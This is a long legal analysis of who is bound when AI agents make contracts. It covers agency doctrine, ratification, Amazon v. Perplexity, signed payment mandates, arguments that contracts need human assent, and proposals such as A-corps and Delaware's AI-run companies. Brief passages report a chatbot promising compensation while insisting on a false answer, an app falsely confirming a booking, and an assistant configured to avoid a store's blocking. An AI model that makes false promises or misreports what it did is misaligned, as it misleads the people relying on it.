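If the supplier can't show it, the manufacturer isn't bound by the contract for 10,000 valves, but it may still have to take some. Under the 1958 *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, when an agent gets only the amount wrong, the principal is liable on the contract as authorised, provided the other side promptly agrees to the smaller deal. The supplier would agree, because the market price has dropped to $8 and it gets $3 more for each valve it sells to the manufacturer at $11.

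| What the court finds | Manufacturer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority for 10,000 valves | loses $30,000 | gains $10,000 |
| Authority for 1,000, which the supplier accepts | loses $3,000 | loses $17,000 |
| No contract | loses nothing | loses $20,000 |

The last row would apply if the supplier delayed, or if the agent had bought something the manufacturer never wanted at all, such as 10,000 pumps. In the middle row, the supplier recovers only $3,000 of the $20,000 in value its stock has lost. That seems harsh on a firm that filled an order from a real customer account, but this row applies only if the court has already found that the supplier should have doubted the order.

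Under the authority view, the outcome of this $27,000 dispute therefore depends on what the supplier knew about this customer's habits. Lawyers would have to establish that from order histories and witnesses, which could easily cost more than the valves.

### Ratification and a weekend of 12,000 contracts

A principal may also ratify a deal that the agent had no power to make, which makes the contract binding as if the agent had had authority from the start. The principal can ratify in words or through conduct, such as using the goods, paying the invoice or staying silent when a reasonable firm would object. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who built a company with AI tools and honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted to customers, which a lawyer would see as ratification.

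The doctrine has limits that keep it from giving the principal the free option to cancel that worries Hoffman. The principal must take the whole contract or none of it. The supplier can withdraw before the principal ratifies, and ratification comes too late if circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the contract would be unfair. A manufacturer that says nothing for three weeks while it watches the price of valves will probably be treated as having accepted them.

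"Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming" (2026), by Bridget McCormack and Hoffman, discusses ratification as one source of litigation. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, runs the American Arbitration Association, which published the paper. According to the association's summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, courts will decide these disputes with doctrines designed for people, and the results will be costly, fragmented and unpredictable unless the companies building agentic commerce help to design something better first. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of a podcast with the pair, also predicts class actions over one error repeated across thousands of deals, disputes about what an agent agreed to, and trouble with irreversible payments, such as some made in stablecoins (digital tokens tied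 to the value of a currency). The association sells arbitration, so it has an interest in the prediction that ordinary courts will struggle, but that doesn't make the prediction wrong.

The pair's hypothetical procurement agent, which makes 12,000 transactions in a weekend, shows how ratification could bind a careful firm. Suppose the suppliers' standard terms include an indemnity clause that nobody at the firm has read, requiring the buyer to cover a supplier's losses if someone else sues over the goods. On Monday the goods start to arrive, the warehouse shelves them, and accounts pays the invoices. Eight months later one product injures somebody, and the supplier sends the buyer its legal bill.

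The buyer's first argument is that its agent had authority to buy goods, not to insure suppliers. This argument may succeed if the clause was unusual for the trade. If such clauses are common, the agent's implied authority to buy probably included accepting them, so the buyer would be bound.

If the clause was unusual, the supplier will argue that the buyer ratified it by keeping the goods, because a buyer can't accept part of a contract and reject the rest. The buyer will answer that a principal must know the material facts before it can ratify, and that it did not know about the clause. Between two firms with human buyers, that answer would often succeed. It is weaker here because a principal that goes ahead knowing it is ignorant of the terms takes the risk of what they contain. A firm that uses software to accept thousands of sets of terms, and has no plan to read any of them, is close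 to that description. Reading 12,000 sets of terms at five minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

Once the first legal bill arrives, the firm knows about the clause and can no longer claim ignorance of it for later deliveries. To reject the clause, it would have to write to its suppliers at once, and it might have to offer to return what it hadn't used. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly argues that a consumer who has a real chance to correct an agent's error and doesn't use it has arguably adopted the purchase. By that reasoning, a "review these orders" screen on Monday morning would help the firm catch errors, but ignoring it would count against the firm.

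### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have said very little about who an AI agent's acts should be attributed to. The most prominent ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), concerns access to a website, not a contract. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which tell it where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't want such agents in its store, and Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

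Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Three appeals court judges set it aside on 4 August.

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about who had entered Amazon's computers. Amazon said that Perplexity had, because Perplexity's servers directed an assistant that acted on its own. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout, and said that any intention behind its clicks was the customer's. The judges mostly agreed with Perplexity. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. On the evidence so far, the user had accessed the store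 with the assistant's help.

A seller who wants to hold the user to whatever the assistant buys could cite the case to support the claim that the customer, not the AI company, is the person acting. But the case doesn't settle whether a customer who sent an assistant to buy 1,000 valves has agreed to buy 10,000, because the defendant was the AI company, no purchase was in dispute, and nobody asked what the users had authorised.

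The judges also relied on the principle that courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law's meaning against liability, since the anti-hacking statute is mainly a criminal law. They worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into accomplices. That principle has no place in contract disputes, where a decision that favours one party disadvantages the other. The ruling was also an early prediction of how Amazon's claims were likely to fare. The judges added, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether the access would count as Perplexity's own if it had more control over the assistant.

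McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the narrowness of the opinion. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman is more uneasy. If an AI company becomes the legally relevant actor once it does enough to help its users, nobody yet knows how much is enough, and if Perplexity isn't liable, its users may be instead. A footnote to the opinion preserves Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service with users. Those terms are a contract, so the question of what a customer agreed to may arise again. A shop that bans agents would also find it hard to claim later that it relied on an agent's authority, though it could still claim that it relied on the customer's log-in.

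### What signed records can prove

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the merchant may have to bear the cost unless it can show that the cardholder authorised the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) raises the question of how a merchant can show this when software made the payment. One answer is a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy, which the user signs with a secret key held on a phone or computer. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the record hasn't been altered since. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes these mandates as the payment industry's way of proving that a person authorised a purchase.

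Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* places Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) at the start of a race to set standards for agentic commerce. AP2 launched with two types of mandate. If the user is present, they sign the actual basket with its price. If they aren't, they sign their conditions in advance, and the agent may buy something that meets them. Mastercard uses a token in place of the card number to tie each agent to a particular user.

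A mandate could have prevented the valve dispute. Suppose the manufacturer signs one for up to 1,000 valves and $12,000 in total, and the supplier's system must check it before accepting an order. The system would reject an order for $110,000. If the supplier accepted the order anyway, it could not claim that it reasonably believed the limit was higher. Under agency law, courts normally disregard a buyer's private instructions to its agent, but here the supplier would know the limit. However, a supplier that knew the buyer would go up to $12 per valve would probably charge $12. To avoid this, the payment network could check the limit instead and tell the supplier only whether the order is within it.

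The signature proves only that someone with the key signed those fields, not that a person authorised the transaction. If the software turned a spoken "one thousand" into 10,000 and a tired manager approved it with a thumbprint, signing that figure would be the manufacturer's own outward act. The enforcement of Zehmer's contract, written on a restaurant check, suggests that a court would hold the manufacturer to it. A mandate also can't cover what it has no field for. A $400 limit on a flight doesn't show whether the traveller would accept a non-refundable fare. Mastercard gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong blue briefs, and asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the shopper should pay to put that right. The company says that it and its partners are still working out the answer.

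Mandates mostly cover the payment, but the rest of the bargain needs a record too. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem*, none of the more than twenty protocols for agentic commerce that existed by March 2026 dealt with terms, acceptance or disputes. The claim promotes a rival project, but it fairly describes systems designed to move money. The arbitration association and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026, after Fisher and McCormack (2026) had made the case for it in a white paper, *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*.

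The Legal Context Protocol identifies contract terms by a fingerprint, a short string of characters produced from the document by a standard calculation. Changing even one letter of the document changes the fingerprint. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent fetches the terms before it commits, checks them against the fingerprint it was quoted, and goes ahead if they match. The system records the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy to show that those were the terms. An early draft of the protocol had three levels of acceptance. For tiny payments the payment itself was enough, for ordinary business services the counterparty signed the fingerprint, and for negotiated deals both sides signed the final text.

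This would stop the buyer in the indemnity case from arguing that the clause was added later, but the other arguments would remain. A matching fingerprint shows which terms the software accepted, while the software's authority to accept an indemnity has to come from the buyer's instructions or conduct. The association says its protocol does not make an agreement enforceable but "makes provable the agreement on which enforceability turns".

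The record may also help suppliers more than buyers. Agency law normally treats what an agent learns on the job as known to the principal, so a supplier will argue that the firm knew about any clause its software fetched and checked. That goes too far for ratification, where knowledge matters because it helps show whether someone with the power to refuse chose not to. But the firm will find it harder to plead ignorance with 12,000 sets of terms on its own server.

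Another gap is that a perfect record of the mandate, the terms and the payment would not show that the valves were the right size, or that they arrived. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, a draft technical standard for disputes between agents, objects that earlier designs have treated a valid cryptographic proof as if it showed that the seller had performed the contract.

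## The view that there is no contract without human assent

On the third view, a contract needs people who agree, so a deal that software makes on its own binds nobody, and the manufacturer owes no damages for the valves. A signed record can prove exactly which terms a program accepted, but on this view it is not evidence of a contract, because no person accepted them.

The fullest argument for this view is James Toomey's *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts* (2026). In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. Toomey thinks an AI agent might be such a being, and he asks how contract law would have to treat a bargain between two of them.

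### Two programs and a thousand widgets

One language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and another replies "You got a deal!" Anyone reading the exchange would say they had agreed. Under the strong form of the objective theory of contract, that is enough to form a contract. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs", whatever the parties had in mind. If that is right, courts must enforce the widget deal, using public money and, ultimately, force.

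Toomey thinks that result is absurd, and he argues that any theory leading to it is therefore wrong. According to Hoffman's account of the article, Toomey calls the scholars who accept the result "rather profoundly out to lunch". His case against them is partly about language and partly about the purpose of contract law.

### Whether machine-generated wording means anything

On one prominent view in philosophy, an utterance means whatever the speaker is trying to communicate. Toomey argues that a language model isn't trying to communicate anything. Other philosophers think a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning regardless of who or what produced it, but even they hold that words count as a message only if there is some intention behind them. If clouds happened to spell out "If you build it, he will come", no one would have made a promise.

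The comparison suits two programs that nobody has set to any purpose much better than it suits the valve order, because a person at the manufacturer started the agent in order to buy valves. A better comparison is a clerk who types an extra zero. Nobody meant 10,000, but anyone can see that the order is for 10,000. A theory of meaning can't settle whether to hold the firm to that figure.

Toomey also assumes that language models have no mental states, which philosophers still dispute. The valve case doesn't depend on this assumption, because even if the agent wanted 10,000 valves, the manufacturer didn't, and the supplier needs the manufacturer's assent.

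Eliza Mik thinks existing law can handle trading through software, but she is much more critical of software that drafts contracts. In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik (2026) argues that language models do not understand words, have no sense of context and cannot reason, so the contracts they draft only look like contracts. Her claim about context is hard to reconcile with an experiment in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). Arbel and Hoffman took real signed contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and practising lawyers 59% of the time. Language models, given only the rest of the contract, were right 88% of the time.

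But the experiment has right answers only because people had negotiated the hidden terms. If two agents write a contract and leave a point open, there may be no human decision to recover. Human parties can even give words a private meaning. In a judge's example that Solan quotes, "one Caterpillar D9G tractor" can mean 500 railroad cars of watermelons if both parties understand it that way. Two agents' principals share no such understanding, so a court would have only the ordinary sense of the words. That is usually enough to tell what an order for valves means, so the argument from meaning is the weaker half of Toomey's case. Toomey himself is cautious, writing that such language may not mean "anything anyone cares about".

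### Reasons to enforce a bargain

The more serious argument is that courts have no reason to enforce the widget deal. Hoffman lists the justifications for enforcement that Toomey considers: autonomy, reliance, "relational solicitude" and "market insight". Courts might enforce promises so that people can bind themselves, to protect someone who acted on a promise and would otherwise suffer, to protect the relationship between the parties, or to let prices reflect what buyers and sellers know and want. All of these depend on somebody having a mind. Two programs have no plans to respect and no relationship to protect, and a missed delivery harms nobody if nobody is waiting for the widgets.

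This seems right for the widget deal, and Hoffman agrees. But in his abstract, Toomey limits the claim to output "entirely disconnected from subjective intent". The valve order is connected to a real wish for valves, a real account and a real supplier. The argument therefore applies to commercial agents only if such a loose connection counts as no connection.

Some theorists also reject the premise that every justification for enforcing contracts is about minds. *Contract as Exchange*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that theories focused on the mental and verbal acts surrounding a contract can't explain modern contracting, which is often anonymous, happens on a huge scale and leaves the terms to the market. Companies are an older difficulty for such theories. Solan reports a historical argument that the objective theory gained ground partly because the rise of the corporation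 made it hard to say whose intention counted. A ninety-page supply agreement between two large firms may well contain clauses that no one at either firm has ever thought about. Courts enforce those clauses anyway, though somebody did at least decide to sign the agreement.

### Solan's reading of the objective test

Toomey rejects the strong theory and adopts Solan's. On this reading, contract law enforces agreements people really made, and the objective test is a rule of evidence for finding them. Courts disregard what a party later says he secretly meant because such testimony is easy to invent and because people usually mean what their words ordinarily mean.

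Solan illustrates the test with a Missouri case from 1907. Embry, who worked for a dry goods company, threatened to quit in the busy season unless his one-year contract was renewed. His boss, McKittrick, told him, "Go ahead, you're all right." McKittrick testified that he had never meant this as a commitment. The court held that his words would bind the company if a reasonable person would have taken them as a commitment and Embry did take them that way.

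Solan argues that cases like Embry's, which textbooks present as proof that intentions don't matter, cover only one combination of what the speaker meant and what the hearer understood. The other combinations lead to different results, even when the words look like a promise to an outsider.

| Speaker meant a promise | Hearer understood a promise | Is the speaker bound? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
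| Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary sale |
| Yes | No | No | Someone returns a lost watch without knowing of the reward |
| No | Yes | Yes, if the hearer's belief was reasonable | Embry's renewal |
| No | No | No | A joke that both people understand |

In the valve case, the manufacturer did not mean to order 10,000. If a sales clerk at the supplier read the order and reasonably believed it, the case is like Embry's, and the manufacturer is bound. Under this rule, which Solan calls "formation estoppel," a speaker whose words reasonably led someone to see a promise may not deny having made one. So the supplier seems to have a contract under the very theory Toomey relies on. Toomey can answer that McKittrick spoke for himself, whereas nobody at the manufacturer ever stated the figure of 10,000. That distinction matters unless letting an agent deal with suppliers is enough like speaking to them.

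If the supplier's own software accepted the order at 3 a.m., the case falls in the last row. Nobody meant to order 10,000 and nobody believed the order was meant, so there is no contract. Two suppliers could receive the same order, buy the same stock and lose the same $20,000, but only the one with a night clerk could sue. A supplier could respond by paying someone to glance at each order, which would put a person back in the process without making anyone more careful.

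Cohen's *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* (2026) offers a rival to Solan's reading that avoids this. Cohen argues that American law uses four objective tests, each for different doctrines. Under the evidentiary test, which mostly governs defences such as mistake, courts infer the parties' real intentions from all evidence except their own testimony. Offer and acceptance depend on how each side reasonably understood the other's words or conduct. If Cohen is right, the contract for 10,000 valves may form first, and the manufacturer's real intention matters only when it pleads mistake. He also connects the test for offer and acceptance to fault, meaning conduct that misleads the other side. Giving an agent the firm's log-in and no spending limit looks like such conduct.

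### Agreeing in advance to a machine's output

Toomey allows an exception when two people agree beforehand to be bound by whatever a language model produces. A court may enforce the result, because it is enforcing their agreement. Lawyers call this technique incorporation by reference, in which a contract adopts the contents of another document without repeating them. Toomey uses it to deal with algorithmic trading, which he concedes is already happening.

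Trading on an exchange fits this view well, since the firms agree to its rules before their programs trade. A manufacturer and a supplier could do the same in a framework agreement, and so could a group of people who join a marketplace knowing that their agents will close deals for them. Anthropic's office experiment came close to the marketplace case.

Most consumer purchases by agents fall outside the exception because they go through the shop's ordinary web pages, and a shop that doesn't know an agent is buying can't have agreed to be bound by the agent's orders. First orders between strangers also fall outside it.

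An agreement to be bound by an AI agent's future orders may not meet the usual test for incorporating outside terms into a contract. A standard American treatise, which Arbel and Hoffman quote, requires that the parties clearly knew of the incorporated terms and assented to them, and nobody can know what an agent will do next week. But courts sometimes stretch the rule. In 2006 a federal court in Connecticut held that a contract's reference to industry rules included later changes to them, because the parties knew changes would come and had used broad language. A court could uphold an agreement about an agent's future orders on similar reasoning.

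Firms could easily satisfy Toomey's requirement of human assent by adding a line to their terms saying that the customer accepts whatever the customer's agent orders. If that line counts as assent even when nobody reads it, the requirement would exclude almost no contracts made by agents. If it doesn't count, many ordinary contracts are also in doubt, because their terms go unread too. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 online software shoppers for a study published in 2014, and Arbel and Hoffman cite their finding that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence. Toomey could reply that those shoppers at least chose the product and saw the price. That distinction is fair, but it supports a much more modest rule, under which a person must settle the main points of the deal and software may accept the rest.

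### Hoffman's replies

Hoffman shares Toomey's doubts about the strong objective theory but would still enforce many deals that agents make. His most direct reply to Toomey is that legislatures already decided the matter by enacting section 14 of UETA. According to Hoffman, Toomey dismisses the idea that the agent's act can be attributed to its user as a fiction that needs its own justification.

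This reply is strong as a prediction about American courts, but it does less to show that the legislatures were right. UETA's drafters also thought a contract needed human intention, and they found it in the programming and use of the machine. An essay published by the University of Ottawa explains why that intention is difficult to find with newer software. The owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by posting the price, and the customer accepts by putting in the money. But people who deploy trading bots have no idea whether the system will make an offer, or on what terms, so the essay argues that they are not "offerors" in any known sense.

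Hoffman's other major objection is that Toomey sorts deals into two classes, those between programs connected to nobody and those in which people adopt a program's output. The disputes that will reach court belong to neither, Hoffman argues, because the principals "authorized the agent but not the transaction." He imagines two agents that negotiate changes to a supplier's published terms. After something goes wrong, the lawyers find the published terms, the negotiated changes, both agents' logs and the platform's settings. Nobody has a standard way to tell which of these is the contract, or whether the arbitration clause in the published terms covers the changes.

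This objection seems right, and the valve order is an example. It shows that Toomey's argument is incomplete, but it doesn't show who should win. A court could take Toomey's side, hold that no person agreed to any of the four documents, and use restitution to sort out what had already changed hands. If the manufacturer had taken and used the valves, it would owe at least their value, and a court might well find that it had ratified the order.

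The third reply is practical: binding the user protects suppliers who rely on the deal, reduces the burden on courts and stops firms from disowning their agents' bad deals. The last concern is sound, but it applies more to a rule that lets only the agent's user cancel. If there is no contract, the supplier can withdraw too. If the market price of valves rises to $14 before delivery, the supplier can refuse to deliver, and the manufacturer loses its $30,000 gain. A firm that wanted its agent's good deals to be binding would have to get a person to confirm them. The two sides are still unequal once one has spent money, since withdrawing costs a supplier with a warehouse full of valves more than it costs the buyer.

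Agents also leave better evidence of intent than Zehmer had. He could offer only his own later account of what he meant when he signed the contract to sell his farm, while the manufacturer can produce its recorded instruction to buy 1,000, made before anyone had a reason to lie. That record makes it harder to dismiss the manufacturer's claimed intention as self-serving, but it does not help the supplier, who could not see it when the order arrived.

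### Whether reliance justifies the whole bargain

Reliance explains why the supplier should get back the $20,000 it lost on the valves, but not why it should get the further $10,000 of profit, or any payment after a midnight cancellation.

Solan's theory separates the question of whether a contract exists from the question of damages more clearly than Hoffman's reply does. Formation estoppel doesn't require the hearer to have lost anything, so a supplier that believed the order has a contract immediately. But Solan doubts that accidental commitments should lead to full expectation damages, so a court could recognise the contract and still refuse the supplier a windfall.

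The supplier might even recover the $20,000 without a contract, by suing for negligence, as in Moffatt's case. It would have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, perhaps by giving the agent no spending limit. It would also have to show that negligence law covers a purely financial loss, which courts are often reluctant to accept. Someone who believes contracts need human assent can accept this result, since it treats the runaway order as an accident. Toomey's argument is therefore a better objection to awarding the $30,000 than to awarding the $20,000.

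### The chatbot that promised compensation

One court has denied legal effect to an AI system's promise. In June 2025 a Chinese man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it stood by its answer and told him, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,000; translation by City News Service). It admitted the mistake after he showed it the university's admissions information. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan in the Hangzhou Internet Court, as the chatbot had suggested.

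The court dismissed the claim and announced the result on 29 December 2025, and neither side appealed. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the full judgment was not public in February 2026. The court's reasons are known from press reports and lawyers' summaries. The newspaper account in 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) gives four grounds for refusing to treat the promise as the company's own:

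- An AI system is not a person in law, so it cannot be anyone's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of its own.
- Neither general social attitudes nor trade practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

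The first ground rules out the idea that the chatbot made a contract for itself. But the absence of a human decision did not settle the case, since the court went on to examine what the company had done with the model and what Liang could reasonably believe. An American court would ask similar questions about apparent authority, though it might have resolved the case more simply because Liang gave nothing in return for the promise.

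The same grounds favor enforcing the valve order. The manufacturer did use its agent to place orders, and suppliers commonly rely on orders from a customer's account. Under article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a contract made through an automated system also has legal effect for the party using the system. The Hangzhou ruling is therefore weak support for Toomey. It concerned a chatbot built to answer questions, and a promise of 100,000 yuan that few people would have taken seriously.

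A more ordinary promise would test this reasoning harder. *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (张, 2026) describes a customer in Zhenjiang who asked an AI app to book a restaurant table in May 2026. The app confirmed the booking, including the time and number of guests, but had no way of contacting the restaurant. The restaurant had promised nothing and had no dealings with the app, so it can hardly be bound. But the customer's reliance on the app's company was far more reasonable than Liang's. In the same article, the law professor Zhang Linghan argues that a company can't excuse itself by calling an answer a hallucination (a falsehood generated by the model) if it failed to take due care or induced unreasonable reliance.

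Courts elsewhere have been stricter about chatbots' false statements. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for what its website chatbot told consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The two decisions are consistent, because the German claim concerned misleading statements, while the Hangzhou court had to decide whether a promise existed. The Hangzhou court also considered negligence and found that the company had displayed prominent warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy, and that Liang had not proved any loss.

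### Declarations of will

Chinese and German law both build contracts from declarations of will, outward expressions of an intention to create a legal obligation. Although this seems to support Toomey's view, since a program has no will to declare, both systems in practice also protect people who rely on appearances. In 1984 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a savings bank's letter that read like a guarantee, although the bank had meant only to report a guarantee it believed it had already given. The court held that such a letter can count as a declaration if the sender could have avoided the misunderstanding with proper care and the recipient actually understood it that way, which is nearly Solan's rule for Embry.

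Under section 119 of the German Civil Code, someone who made a declaration by mistake may cancel it, but must do so promptly. Section 122 makes that person pay what the other side lost by relying on the declaration, up to what the deal was worth to them. German lawyers disagree about whether an agent's choice of the wrong quantity is this kind of mistake or merely a bad decision, which the law does not usually excuse. If it is this kind of mistake, the manufacturer can cancel the order for 10,000 valves the next morning and pay the supplier $20,000. It would owe almost nothing if it had cancelled at midnight, and nothing if the supplier should have realised that the order was a mistake.

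## The view that the AI agent itself should be the contracting party

Under every view so far, the valve supplier has someone to bring a claim against. Suppose instead that the order came from an agent whose owner, a small trading company, closed last year without switching it off. The agent still buys and sells parts and pays from a digital wallet. It orders 10,000 valves, the price falls, and it doesn't pay. The supplier can't collect from a company that no longer exists, and there is no longer a principal whose conduct could have made the order look authorised. If a contract needs human assent, no contract exists. The supplier is left with valves worth $20,000 less than it paid for them, even if the wallet holds $50,000.

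On the fourth view, the supplier should be able to sue for that money. The contracting party would be the agent itself or, in the versions lawmakers are now considering, a company the agent runs.

Agents with no owner are probably rare, but users who can't be found or can't pay are an ordinary problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the person behind an agent may be dead, broke, hard to locate or outside the court's jurisdiction.

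### What a court needs before it can enforce

To collect a debt, a court has to identify the debtor, give it a chance to answer, and find something to seize, and each step is difficult when the debtor is software.

Identifying the agent is the hardest problem for this view. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source models. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy of the assistant that approved the connection. The assistant and its seventeen copies might count as one agent or as eighteen, and a court would have to choose before it could hold any of them responsible.

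A program also can't own anything under present law. The money in the wallet belongs to somebody, perhaps the closed company's creditors or former shareholders, and a court that seized it would be taking their property. Delivering legal papers to a program also doesn't oblige anybody to reply.

A corporation has no body or mind either, but it avoids these problems by having a registered name, its own property and an address for legal papers. The main proposals would therefore give an AI agent a company to run, without making the software itself a legal person.

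### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to be people the law can identify, and AI systems would run it.

An action counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the company's secure digital certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems below it. If the valve order carries the certificate, the A-corp bought the valves, and it doesn't matter legally which copy of which model placed the order. A subordinate with permission to spend up to $12,000 shouldn't be able to sign for $110,000. Payment mandates can set similar limits, but the certificate also establishes whose assets will be used to pay.

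Arbel and colleagues call tracing an AI agent's action to a human owner "thin" identity, and they think the law needs more. Owners can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, so they argue that the law should also deter the AI systems themselves. That requires penalizing a unit with stable goals of its own, and they call identifying such a unit "thick" identity. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does.

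They expect A-corps to turn into units of the right kind without anyone drawing the boundaries. An AI system needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that shares control with an agent pursuing other goals may lose everything, so it has a reason to be careful about which agents it trusts. A-corps whose managers choose badly run out of money and close. Each one that survives should behave like a single agent that wants to avoid paying damages.

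The argument about owners is much stronger than the argument about deterrence. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation to show that AI systems respond to legal incentives, in which language models change their choices as the expected payoffs change. This is decent evidence that a model will weigh a penalty it is told about, but not that competition would eliminate careless AI managers over many years, which nobody has yet observed. Penalties also stop working when a company has little money left. An A-corp with $5,000 loses the same $5,000 whether it fails to pay a debt of that size or one of $500,000. But a contract claim doesn't depend on deterring anyone. The supplier will get its $30,000 if the certificate identifies the debtor and the debtor has the money.

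Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption will be enough. Users risk liability for what their AI agents do, so they would rather those actions were hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues therefore want legislators to require A-corps eventually, and to enforce this by controlling access to things AI agents can't easily do without, such as American markets and computing power. This is also their answer to Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms. He thought they would mostly be useful for crime and might move to whichever country regulated them least.

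The supplier in the opening case needs that mandate too. Without it, an agent with no owner and no certificate could still send orders, and a supplier that filled them without asking for a certificate would be no better off than before. Voluntary A-corps protect only sellers who check for certificates, though courts could encourage checking by refusing to enforce contracts made by unregistered agents.

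### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that several American states already recognise companies governed by blockchain software (programs that run on a shared public ledger). Delaware's proposal is unusual because an AI agent would be the company's legally recognised manager. Directors of a Delaware corporation must currently be human. Delaware matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

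The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to draft rules for testing AI agents in corporate governance, after a joint resolution of the state legislature. A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager, and it could sue and be sued in its own name. Anyone suing it would deliver the papers to its registered agent, a representative with a staffed office in Delaware, or to the Secretary of State if that fails.

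The draft stipulates answers to two questions that trouble scholars. Desai and Riedl hold that software can't be an agent in law because it can't consent, but section 81-301 provides that the manager "is an agent of the AIC". Toomey doubts that a program means anything by its words. Under section 81-103, a court would presume that the AI agent intended every act it took, along with any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. The court would also presume that the company knows whatever the agent can derive from its training, which is a great deal for a large language model. An AIC that ordered 10,000 valves would therefore struggle to argue that it had meant 1,000.

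The owner keeps more control than the publicity suggests. Under section 81-702 of the draft, only the owner may bring a lawsuit in the company's name. If valve prices rose to $14 and the supplier refused to deliver, the AI manager could not take the supplier to court. Yet Norm Ai founder John Nay and Delaware Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), arguing for the AIC in the Fortune article *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the company can sue "at the agent's direction".

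An AIC also dissolves if its owner dies, goes bankrupt or is itself dissolved, because it then has no member. If the abandoned trading agent had been running an AIC, the company would have dissolved when its owner closed. The owner's legal representative or a court-appointed receiver could then have collected the money in the wallet and paid the supplier.

AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who owns it, that the owner has limited liability, when the test ends, and that the state does not endorse it. Disputes would go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. The draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals so, read literally, it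 keeps consumers out of the trial.

Nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the plan.

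### The Argentine bill

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to rewrite its companies law. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, companies could do business through AI agents with no employees, as long as they put "Automated" in their names. The change would be permanent rather than a trial. The present law doesn't provide for a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*.

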